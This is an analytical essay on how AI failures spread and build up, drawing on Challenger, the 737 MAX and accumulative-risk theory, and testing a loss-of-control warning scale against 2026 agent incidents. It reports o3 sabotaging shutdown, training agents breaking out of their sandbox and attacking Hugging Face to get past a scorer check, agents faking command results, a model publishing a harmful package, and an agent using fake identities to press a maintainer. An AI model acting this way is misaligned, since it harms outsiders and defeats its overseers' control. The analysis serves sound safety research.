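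People may also blame AI too readily. The senators' letter cites a US strike in Minab, Iran, in which a targeting platform had reportedly relied on outdated geographical data. Many people suspected AI after the strike hit a school, but *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and other sources who blamed people. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites the *Los Angeles Times*, investigators found that an analyst's note had gone unread and that military computer systems did not share information. In the ship incident, investigators would need the chatbot's logs to distinguish the model's error from the analyst's.

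Evidence from outside the military suggests that the analyst's behaviour was not unusual. Defense One (2026) reports that researchers at Wharton found that people spent less and less time checking a language model's results, and followed its judgement even when they knew it was wrong. This behaviour makes more such errors likely, but the research doesn't show how often they would get past commanders, who are supposed to question a report before sending people to board a ship.

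### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced this idea to explain why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on January 28, 1986. Rubber rings sealed the joints between the segments of the shuttle's booster rockets. The design allowed for no damage to these rings, yet hot gas had eroded one as early as the shuttle's second flight, in 1981.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan describes how engineers and managers came to accept damage to a joint in the space shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers found damage, formally recognised it as a risk, studied it, and concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety. Managers accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew and returned. The next time engineers found similar damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design. The night before Challenger's last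 launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching in the cold because cold rubber seals poorly. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. A joint failed, and all seven people on board died.

Vaughan argues that nobody had to break a rule, because the official procedures had turned a warning into an acceptable risk. All 24 earlier flights had survived, but even if every flight had carried the same risk, that record could only show with 95% confidence that the chance of disaster was below about 12% per flight. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that people had looked only at the flights with damaged rings, which showed no clear link to temperature. The link was obvious once the commission included the flights without damage. Rings had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or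 below, but on only three of twenty at 66°F or above.

Perrow thought Vaughan gave too much weight to culture and too little to power. Engineers had objected, and managers had overruled them. The dispute affects the remedy, because better statistics would help people who honestly misread the record but not people who lack the authority to stop a launch.

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI agents. Attackers can hide instructions in a web page or document that an agent reads, and no developer has found a reliable defence. Rehberger argued that companies keep giving agents more access anyway, and mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. A coding agent asks permission before each command, but users can switch these requests off. In Anthropic's coding tool, the option that does this has the word "dangerously" in its name. Programmers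 make the same mistake when they switch the requests off because the first few hundred commands were harmless.

Relaxing a check after good experience is sometimes reasonable, since the agent may have become more reliable. It is a mistake if that experience never tested the danger the check guards against. A thousand harmless sessions are decent evidence about an agent's ordinary errors, but if no attacker planted instructions in any of them, they are almost no evidence about how the agent would respond to planted instructions.

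The idea that repeated success leads people to loosen controls has so far explained behaviour in AI better than it has explained any accident. Carlucci and colleagues include this gradual loosening among their scenarios, but nobody has published a before-and-after record of an AI company where staff dropped a safeguard after repeated success and its absence then caused serious harm. The lack of such a record isn't strong evidence against the mechanism, because the loosening might look unremarkable until an accident happens. A developer could look for the pattern by recording why it granted each exception to a safeguard. It would be worrying if the reason were often that nothing had gone wrong so far.

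### Competitive pressure

Competition gives people a reason to weaken safeguards deliberately, whereas normalisation of deviance can weaken them without anyone intending it. Competition can also weaken several safeguards at once. A developer that fears a rival may shorten its tests, release to more customers and postpone improvements to its monitoring. Its customers, who have rivals too, may skip their own checks. A government that fears falling behind another country may hesitate to intervene. Competition is therefore a common cause of failure across these safeguards. If it doubled the failure rate of each of four otherwise independent safeguards, all four would fail together sixteen times as often.

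Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the race to build AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team that is slightly behind can therefore win by being slightly less careful. In the model, adding teams or telling them how capable their rivals are can make the outcome more dangerous. These results follow largely from the assumptions that safety slows a team down and that only the winner's choice matters. In a market where customers avoid unreliable products, some safety work would help a team win.

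The Boeing 737 MAX is the best real case of competition helping to weaken several safeguards at once. Boeing launched the aircraft in 2011, under pressure from a new Airbus model that used less fuel. A 2020 investigation by the US House transportation committee found that this pressure had affected the design, the schedule and the treatment of pilots. A new automatic system could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing left the system out of the pilots' manual and resisted requiring simulator training, which would have made the aircraft less attractive to airlines. The regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Competition did not cause every failure, since Indonesian investigators also found errors in maintenance and in the crew's response to the first emergency.

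The evidence about AI companies is thinner. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days to assess new models, down from months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient, which may be true, and shorter tests are not necessarily worse. The same month, OpenAI said in its revised safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after confirming that this would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. The clause shows that a company can openly make its safety rules depend on what competitors do, but not that OpenAI has used it or that harm followed.

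The military evidence is more direct. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to remove barriers to AI use across the armed forces, and Ynetnews attributes the haste partly to fears of falling behind China. Officials told CNN that different units were using different tools under inconsistent safety standards, and veteran intelligence officers described growing pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly. If they are right, a single policy to speed up AI use may have weakened both the analyst's check and the rules that should have required it. The near-boarding came within months of the announcement, which fits this explanation but is weak evidence for it, since an analyst in a hurry might have made the same mistake a year earlier.

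Some safeguards have survived the pressure. The senators write in their letter that a leading American AI company was reluctant to let the military use its products in fully autonomous lethal operations, despite what they call harassment by the Pentagon. One supplier's refusal protects less if a competitor is willing to sell to the military for the same use.

### Comparing the mechanisms

The table separates what people have observed with AI from the most serious well-documented case of each mechanism elsewhere.

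| Mechanism | Evidence with modern AI | Serious case in another system | Recovery from that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | No clear case of a chain reaction between organisations | 2010 Flash Crash | Most prices within half an hour |
| Correlated failure | Measured in tests, and seen in a flawed ChatGPT update | CrowdStrike outage, more than $5 billion in losses | Most computers within days |
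| Misplaced reliance | Common in ordinary use. The near-boarding is unconfirmed | False accusation against the *Yinhe* | The ship was cleared after several weeks |
| Normalisation of deviance | Plausible from how people use agents, but not yet traced to a serious accident | Challenger, 7 deaths | Shuttles flew again after 32 months |
| Competitive pressure | Reports of shorter tests and looser rules, not yet traced to a serious accident | Boeing 737 MAX, 346 deaths | US regulators lifted their grounding order after 20 months |

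Correlated failure and misplaced reliance have the best evidence from AI, though the confirmed cases caused limited harm. The evidence for the other three mechanisms comes mainly from other industries. It leaves little doubt that the mechanisms can take a failure past the legal threshold for catastrophe, since each of the two 737 MAX crashes killed more than 50 people.

None of these cases left a whole society unable to recover. People died, but investigators found the causes, regulators grounded the aircraft and airlines flew other models. Each recovery depended on people and institutions that the failure had not reached. The cases therefore support the premises about spread and failed safeguards, but provide almost no support for the premise that recovery fails.

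The near-boarding differs from the other cases in what could have followed if the last safeguard had failed. The error did not need to spread to thousands of computers to be dangerous, because the report had already reached people with weapons and the authority to use them. A war between nuclear powers could destroy some of the institutions that recovery depends on. An ordinary AI failure could contribute to such a war only if other people's decisions escalated it much further than in this case. The decisive safeguards against that would be commanders' judgement and a working line of communication between the two governments.

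## Harm that builds up without a single large event

After the CrowdStrike outage and the 737 MAX crashes, people relied on working institutions to repair the damage. Years of smaller harms could weaken such institutions until society can no longer recover from a shock it would once have absorbed. Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that AI could cause an existential catastrophe this way even if no single failure spread very far.

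### The decisive and accumulative hypotheses

The philosopher Kasirzadeh calls the more familiar view the decisive hypothesis. It concerns an abrupt event in which a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In Nick Bostrom's best-known example, such a system aims to make as many paperclips as possible. It kills people because they might switch it off and because it can turn their bodies into paperclips.

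The accumulative hypothesis needs no superintelligence. It has four premises:

1. Harms from different AI systems interact.
2. Together they weaken society's resilience, meaning its capacity to absorb damage and recover.
3. Resilience has a threshold, below which society becomes unstable.
4. Once society is below the threshold, a modest shock causes a collapse that nobody can reverse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack infrastructure, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Governments, including democratic ones, watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control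 more than 70% of the world's wealth.

In this scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. Already unstable markets crash. People who no longer trust official information resist efforts to restore order, and AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail. Governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

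The trigger in this story, a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents, is large enough to be a catastrophe for a healthy society too, so the story doesn't show how much the earlier harms contributed. A better test would compare the same attack on two societies, one with the earlier harms and one without. If the healthy society restored its power and markets within weeks and the other never did, the accumulated harm would have caused the difference.

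Kasirzadeh supports the scenario with systems analysis, which researchers also use to study financial crises and climate tipping points. She follows a disturbance through four stages. It starts in one place, for example as a bug in one AI model, and then spreads to connected systems. Feedback amplifies it, for example when one system's false output becomes another's input. Finally, the whole network crosses a threshold and changes abruptly.

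In the decisive case, a single system causes the disturbance and can reach every part of society, and each gain in computing power helps it to gain more. In the accumulative case, many AI systems disturb different parts of the economy, politics and the military, and these disturbances reinforce one another. Kasirzadeh's diagrams of the two cases help in deciding which connections to investigate. But they don't include estimates of how strong the connections are, and networks with identical connections can either settle down after a disturbance or collapse, depending on those strengths.

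### Why the rate of recovery matters most

An invented model shows how much depends on recovery. Suppose that a society's resilience starts at 100, each shock removes 10 points, and society regains 8 points before the next shock. Just after the nth shock, resilience is:

R(n) = 100 − 10n + 8(n − 1) = 92 − 2n

Resilience falls to 40 at the 26th shock and below 40 at the 27th. If society instead regains all 10 points after each shock, resilience never falls below 90. The table shows other recovery rates.

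| Recovery between shocks | Resilience just after the 27th shock | First shock that takes resilience below 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 90 | Never |
| 9 points | 64 | 52nd |
| 8 points | 38 | 27th |
| 5 points | Already below 40 | 12th |
| 80% of everything lost so far | 87.5 | Never |

An incident database would list the same 27 shocks for all five societies. If it were complete, it would help show how often shocks occur. If they came twice as often and society recovered at the same pace per year, it would regain only 4 points between shocks instead of 8, and would fall below 40 at the tenth shock. But a count of shocks cannot show whether society recovers fully between them, and neither can Hoffmann's chains of harm, which end at the injury or loss.

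Even a careful study of one recovery might not show how a society will recover from later shocks. After a first loss of 10 points, a society that always regains 8 points looks exactly like one that regains 80% of its losses. The difference appears only later, because the second society repairs more as the damage grows. Real societies often do this, at least until they run out of money, skilled people or time.

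Kasirzadeh compares accumulating AI risk to greenhouse gases and nuclear weapons. The comparison with greenhouse gases works for harms that last. Carbon dioxide builds up because much of it stays in the atmosphere for centuries, whereas a wrong dose suggested by a chatbot does no lasting damage if a pharmacist corrects it. Nuclear weapons support her argument less well, because governments reversed the build-up, cutting the world's warheads from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 now.

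### Compounding and thresholds

The model so far only adds harms together. Harms would compound if each shock caused an extra loss equal to a tenth of the resilience already missing. With 8 points of recovery between shocks, society's resilience would then fall below 40 at the 14th shock instead of the 27th. With full recovery, compounding makes no difference, because no resilience is missing when the next shock arrives.

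Some pairs of harms could plausibly compound. If deepfakes lead people to doubt official announcements, a later cyberattack becomes harder to manage. Some evidence from outside AI suggests that trust affects how well a society handles a shock. In *The Lancet* in 2022, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators compared 177 countries and found lower infection rates where people had more trust in their government and in one another. This is a correlation, and it doesn't show that AI is reducing trust. Other pairs of harms probably just add up. Copyright infringement by an image generator, for example, seems unlikely to make a trading error worse.

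Nobody has found a threshold for society as a whole. Kasirzadeh says that setting one would require risk assessments, historical trends, expert opinion and continuous monitoring, and leaves the task for other work. She considers the objection that her model is too complex to be useful, but argues that the complexity is realistic and that researchers could handle it with simulations and monitoring systems. They could, but a simulation would need measured rates of damage and recovery. Without them, a modeller could make the simulation end in either collapse or stability by choosing the numbers, as the table shows.

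Marten Scheffer and colleagues, whom Kasirzadeh cites, explained in 2009 that many systems, including ecosystems, recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. If societies behave the same way, lengthening recovery times would be a warning even if nobody knew where the threshold was. However, some systems tip without slowing down first, and the method needs long, consistent records, which do not exist for AI incidents.

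### Why a collapse might be permanent

Kasirzadeh acknowledges that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, but replies that today's world is far more interconnected. Her example is COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread around the world, but also of recovery, since world output fell by about 3% in 2020 and passed its earlier level the following year. Global connections can also help countries recover by carrying vaccines, money and engineers.

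A permanent collapse would require something that keeps the rate of recovery at zero indefinitely. Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in wars and widespread breakdown, which could delay rebuilding for decades. But the scenario doesn't explain why survivors in less damaged places could never rebuild, which is the question Sienicki and Sienicki raise.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, better explain why the harm would be permanent, though they describe a different outcome, in which civilisation keeps running but people lose the power to change its course. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them,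 so an ideology that destroys its followers tends to disappear with them.

AI could weaken this dependence by replacing people in each role. Companies that kept humans in charge would lose business to companies that didn't, and governments would face similar pressure from rival states. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states funded by oil revenue, which need little tax from their citizens and so have less reason to listen to them. With AI, a government might also need fewer human soldiers and police officers, who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

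Attempts to protect people from one harm could cause another. If AI took most jobs, a government might tax the profits from AI and pay everyone an income, which would relieve poverty but make citizens dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people remain comfortable but have a shrinking share of influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to obtain food, land or energy. Disempowerment would be permanent if, by the time people tried to reverse it, their votes had no influence and they could no longer bargain or revolt.

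This route to catastrophe requires no deployment failures. People's influence could keep declining even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked and the number of incidents fell to zero. Wages could also be a misleading indicator. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise early in automation and collapse shortly before AI can do every task.

The weakest part of their argument is how much they attribute to governments' dependence on their citizens. Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast a government's need for its citizens' taxes. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers and soldiers, so it is only a partial test of what would happen if AI filled those roles too.

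Chin models a similar process, in which AI displaces workers until people can no longer afford basic necessities. No single AI system causes the harm, so repairing a faulty model would not be enough. Chin therefore places much of the response after deployment, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

### Whether people would resist

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe societies that slide towards disaster without serious opposition. Workers have often fought new machines. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. Jedlička also notes that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals,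 who may be better at organising than earlier workers.

Jedlička claims that both accounts include only feedback that makes things worse. This is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose graph of the accumulative path shows partial recoveries. But resistance does no good in her analysis. When citizens resist surveillance, governments respond with more of it. She assumes that society's capacity to correct itself declines, but that is the claim that needs evidence.

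History shows that people are likely to resist, but not that they will succeed. Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues also expect resistance, but argue that an AI-run security force could predict and stop protests. So the disagreement is partly about timing. A strike works while an employer still needs the strikers, so resistance has a much better chance before automation is nearly complete.

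Differences between countries might help as well. Jedlička expects AI to develop at different speeds in the United States, the European Union and China because their laws and institutions differ. People in one region could then learn from another's mistakes, and a collapse in one region might not spread to the others. But Kulveit and colleagues worry that a country which gives up some of AI's economic benefits to protect its citizens' influence will become weaker than its rivals. If so, the most powerful countries could be those whose citizens have the least influence.

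Resistance could also cause shocks. Jedlička imagines a conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost theirs to it. Fear could cause damage before the technology does, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and make it fail. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of extremely advanced AI, whether or not anyone builds it. In the invented model, an active society might raise its recovery from 8 points to 10 but also make each shock larger.

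### What researchers have measured

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several measures of declining human influence, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much popular culture it creates, and how complex laws have become, but they report no results. They also suggest tracking labour's share of national income, which they say stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century. On a narrower measure from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which covers businesses outside farming, labour's share fell to about 54% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Most of the decline since 2000 came before ChatGPT existed, so AI cannot be the main cause.

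Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues came closer to measuring resilience by examining how well people worked without AI after getting used to it. Their 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* covered four Polish medical centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found adenomas, which can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced the technology and in 22.4% afterwards.

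If AI caused the drop, the doctors had become less able to take over when the system failed. The researchers compared two periods instead of assigning doctors to AI at random, so differences in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. They also did not test how quickly the doctors' skills would return. An outage would cause only brief trouble if a week of practice restored those skills, but if recovery took years, or new doctors never learned the skills, the loss would be much more like the lasting damage that the accumulative hypothesis requires.

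### A build-up of access

Danger can also build up without any harm, as people give AI systems more access to things that matter. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research, 2025) calls the result a "state of vulnerability". Society enters this state when an advanced AI system has, or could obtain, enough ability and access to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. That could be misalignment, meaning the system has goals its developers did not intend, or an ordinary malfunction.

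Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They use these to distinguish three degrees:

- A deviation does limited harm and is easy to contain. Its cost is below about $1.4 billion, a threshold based on a US government assessment of national risks. The deletion of Jason Lemkin's database is one of their examples.
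- Bounded loss of control does great damage and is hard, but possible, to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as with human extinction. The other four scenarios belong here.

The graph by Stix and colleagues is useful for separating events as different as a deleted database and human extinction, but it does not represent slow harm well. They wanted to rate each scenario on both severity and persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt, but they had so little information about persistence that they used the same cost estimate for both. The graph therefore cannot show that a harm is small each year but almost impossible to stop, and they list such cases as a subject for future research. They also exclude human disempowerment because it is too uncertain.

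Stix and colleagues' most pessimistic conclusion is that a society in a state of vulnerability will almost inevitably face a loss of control, because nobody can guarantee that an AI system will never malfunction. Whether that follows depends on how the risk changes over time. If the chance of a triggering failure is 1% a year, the chance of at least one in a century is about 63%. If the annual chance starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance of ever having one stays below 2%. An industry that learns from its failures might come closer to the second case. Stix and colleagues would reply that each new model, use or permission changes the risk, so past improvements may not last. They also accept that strong safeguards could postpone a loss of control indefinitely, and society could recover from most of the concrete scenarios they found.

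Access is easier to measure than resilience. A company can list its agents' permissions and withdraw the ones they don't need. This becomes harder once the company has dismissed the people who used to do the work, and the build-up of access then starts to resemble gradual disempowerment.

### Present harms and existential risk

People who study AI's present harms and people who study existential risk have often seen each other as a distraction. In 2023 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said the concerns of Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for her work on bias in AI, were different from his and not as "existentially serious". That March, Gebru and three colleagues had criticised an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, arguing its focus on hypothetical risks ignored the harm AI was already doing.

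Kasirzadeh thinks the accumulative hypothesis can reconcile the two groups. If manipulation, surveillance and job losses can combine into an existential catastrophe, someone who cares only about existential risk has a reason to reduce them. Researchers could also share methods, and regulators could look for ways that harms in their separate areas interact.

Someone concerned with present harms might reject the terms of this agreement. A man arrested because of a facial recognition error deserves a remedy even if his arrest has no effect on the stability of civilisation. If regulators ranked harms by their contribution to a future collapse, they might put his case near the bottom.

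Someone concerned with existential risk could object that the hypothesis doesn't describe a new kind of catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, uses "catastrophe" to mean "a single decisive event rather than any combination". He uses "existential risk factor" for conditions, such as a war between great powers, that make an existential catastrophe more likely. A loss of public trust could be a risk factor. Limiting that loss would be worthwhile, but it would not keep a superintelligent system under control.

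Kasirzadeh largely accepts that last point. She recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI, similar to the controls on nuclear weapons, and a network of bodies that monitor different sectors for accumulating harm. She also sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. That may be fair when neither has a reliable probability, but it is of little use to a government deciding how to divide a budget between them.

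There is some evidence against the fear that concern about catastrophic risk crowds out concern about present harms. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but did not make them less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The two concerns could still compete for money and legislators' time, which are more limited than worry. That competition would matter least for measures that people with either concern have reason to support, such as ensuring that a hospital can treat patients when its AI systems are down.

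## Indicators and warning levels, tested on the 2026 agent incidents

When people give AI systems a little more access every year, nobody can point to the day the danger became serious. Intelligence agencies had a similar problem during the Cold War, when they needed to recognise preparations for an attack before it began. Their method, called indications and warning, is to list the steps an enemy would take before attacking, such as moving troops and equipment, and then watch for them.

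A good warning sign is rare unless an attack is coming. In January 2022, American officials told Reuters that Russia had moved blood supplies close to Ukraine. Armies often move tanks near a border for exercises, but exercises need very little donated blood, and it keeps for only about six weeks. The blood was therefore better evidence of an invasion than the tanks.

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, applies the method to AI. The purpose is to give warning before people lose the ability to constrain an AI system or undo what it has done. In its scheme, an indicator is a behaviour that would be a warning if seen, such as an agent gaining access that nobody authorised. An indication is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred, such as a log that shows an agent gaining that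 access.

### The indicators and the levels

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose seven indicators:

- scheming: covertly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing to cooperate
- manipulation: exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight
- deception: creating false beliefs, by misstating something or leaving it out
- self-preservation: avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement
- unauthorised resource acquisition: obtaining access, permissions or human help beyond what anyone has allowed
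- goal misgeneralisation: competently pursuing the wrong goal, one that happened to produce the right results in training
- drift: gradually losing good behaviour over the time a model is in use

The list comes mainly from four closed meetings of AI companies, researchers and policy experts in 2025. Cold War analysts could study how earlier attacks had begun, but no AI system has yet permanently escaped human control, so nobody can check which of these behaviours would come first, or whether any would precede an escape.

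Some of the seven are probably much better signs than others. In 79 of 100 trials by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism. Clearer instructions that shutdown took priority made sabotage rarer, though some models still did it. Resisting shutdown is close to the definition of loss of control, so it deserves attention even if confusing instructions explain part of the result.

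Goal misgeneralisation is far more common and usually harmless. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe an agent trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right. They also classify insecure code from coding assistants under this indicator, although careless human programmers write insecure code too.

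The evidence for drift is weaker still. The cited study compared the March and June 2023 versions of ChatGPT's models and found changes in behaviour. But OpenAI had updated the models in between, so the study does not show that ordinary use weakened their alignment.

The warning levels run from 0 to 5. "Production" here means real use, as opposed to research or testing.

| Level | Name | Criteria |
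|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2 | Medium | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings that point to the same indicator. Behaviour in real use is sporadic |
| 3 | High | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern. Two or more indicators in the same system or context. Sporadic behaviour becoming more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
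| 4 | Severe | Widespread production incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment, measurable harm. Systems that can operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5 | Emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective and harm at scale. A system that has successfully pursued misaligned goals on its own, with effects that cascade through connected systems |

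In February 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues took no position on which level the world had reached. Within six months, there were several new incidents to consider.

### How agents broke into Hugging Face

In its technical report on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI traces the behaviour behind it to May 8, when an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using online files it could not open. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet by attacking an internal store of software packages, one of the few tools it had. Four days later, another agent needed a missing file of protein data and left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Others found notes there and added their own. By May 26, some agents had used the store to get onto the internet, and around then an OpenAI team noticed some of the activity.

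On June 26 agents took administrator control of the store during ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff on call traced it to the test but advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 4 the agents' traffic crashed the store, and this time responders discovered the intrusion, took the store offline and blocked the routes they knew about. But incident response leaders did not realise how significant the agents' message board was, and testing resumed on July 7.

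The next day agents found another way onto the internet, built a new message board, and found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed publicly online. Between July 11 and 13 they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on 41 of the workers that process its datasets and to copy four private code repositories.

Hugging Face locked the agents out on July 13 and announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems only on July 19. As Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard they no longer worked.

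METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents were trying to do. Three researchers, one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of those had joined the attack.

In ExploitGym, each agent must break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. For an estimated 30–40% of the programs, the flaw does not make this possible. Within hours, agents had worked out how to generate the codes without breaking into anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the codes. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to get past this check. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym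 had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the codes they had generated.

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few showed some restraint, including one that refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner and ask for access, which would have used email credentials from a system the agents had hacked. The agent that proposed the plan dropped it. A third had a key that could have deleted running machines at Hugging Face and chose not to delete them, but it continued the attack. METR found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that considered it.

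In at least 96 transcripts, an agent faked results by appearing to run one command when it had run another. The fakes METR found were small experiments, and agents generally discussed them as a way to fool the scorer rather than people.

### The Anthropic and AISI tests

Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported on a review of 141,006 runs of its evaluations, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). In six of those runs, the earliest in April, Claude models reached the internet, and they gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left a live connection.

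In one case Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which ran on 15 computers whose owners had nothing to do with the test. Before publishing it, the model wrote in its reasoning that doing this on the real internet would be an attack and was "not okay", but then concluded that the environment was staged.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and this is one of the few figures in the incident record with a denominator. It probably understates the danger, because a run can go wrong in this way only if it has a live connection, and most of the 141,006 may not have had one.

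The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its own report on August 4. Its testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that block hacking. In the most serious case, a Claude agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The agent invented online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer recognised the attempt and refused. According to IST, AISI considers this the first clear case of autonomy and deception risks appearing in a real-world setting without specific prompting.

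According to IST, AISI recorded 17 unsanctioned actions, 15 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Other accounts give a total of 19. The discrepancy doesn't affect the maintainer's case, but it is another reason not to rank the two models on these figures, which mean little without the number of runs each model had.

Human attackers have succeeded with the same approach. Over more than two years, someone using the name Jia Tan gained the trust of the maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression tool found in most Linux systems, while accounts that were probably fake pressed the maintainer to share control. In early 2024 Jia Tan added a hidden backdoor. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it by chance after noticing that logins took half a second longer than usual. Most systems had not yet installed the compromised version. The AISI agent failed at an earlier step, but the XZ case shows that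 a maintainer can be persuaded to trust an attacker.

### Which safeguards held

| | Hugging Face attack | Anthropic's evaluations | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off by design | Filters against hacking, and the automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products | Some safety filters. There was no live monitoring | Filters against hacking. There was no live monitoring, and testers allowed internet access |
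| Failed | Isolation from the internet and from other agents, and OpenAI's response to earlier alerts | Isolation from the internet, and the accuracy of the instructions | The agent's own restraint |
| Held | Hugging Face's detection and lockout | Nothing clearly stopped the runs. Anthropic's later review found them | The maintainer's judgement |
| Known harm | Stolen credentials and code, and access to limited internal data | Access to three organisations' systems, and harmful code on 15 computers | None known |
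| Needed for serious harm | Changes to models or software that many people download, or the same access at a hospital or power company | A destructive package that stayed online longer and reached far more people | Approval of the code, wide distribution, and nobody finding it in time |

None of these incidents came close to the legal threshold for catastrophe. But in two of the three, the safeguard that worked belonged to an outsider who had never agreed to take part in a test. IST points out that Hugging Face was unusually well placed to catch the intruders because it uses AI in its defences. An analyst scoring the attack as a precursor should therefore ask how often an ordinary company would have detected it.

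The attack also shrank because a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on July 12. METR could not establish why, but suspects that some outside process ended their runs. An analyst should not count this as a safeguard until someone can show that it would work again.

### Why the same incidents fit several levels

IST placed the incidents at Level 2 on August 6, nearly three weeks before OpenAI and METR published their reports. It found two indicators in the Hugging Face attack, unauthorised resource acquisition and goal misgeneralisation, but only the first in Anthropic's evaluations. In the AISI case it found resource acquisition, deception and manipulation.

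As the scale is worded, this mapping suggests a level higher than Level 2. The criteria for Level 3 include two indicators in the same system, and those for Level 4 include three in a single case. The executive summary of the February report leaves out the two-indicator criterion, but the full scale includes it.

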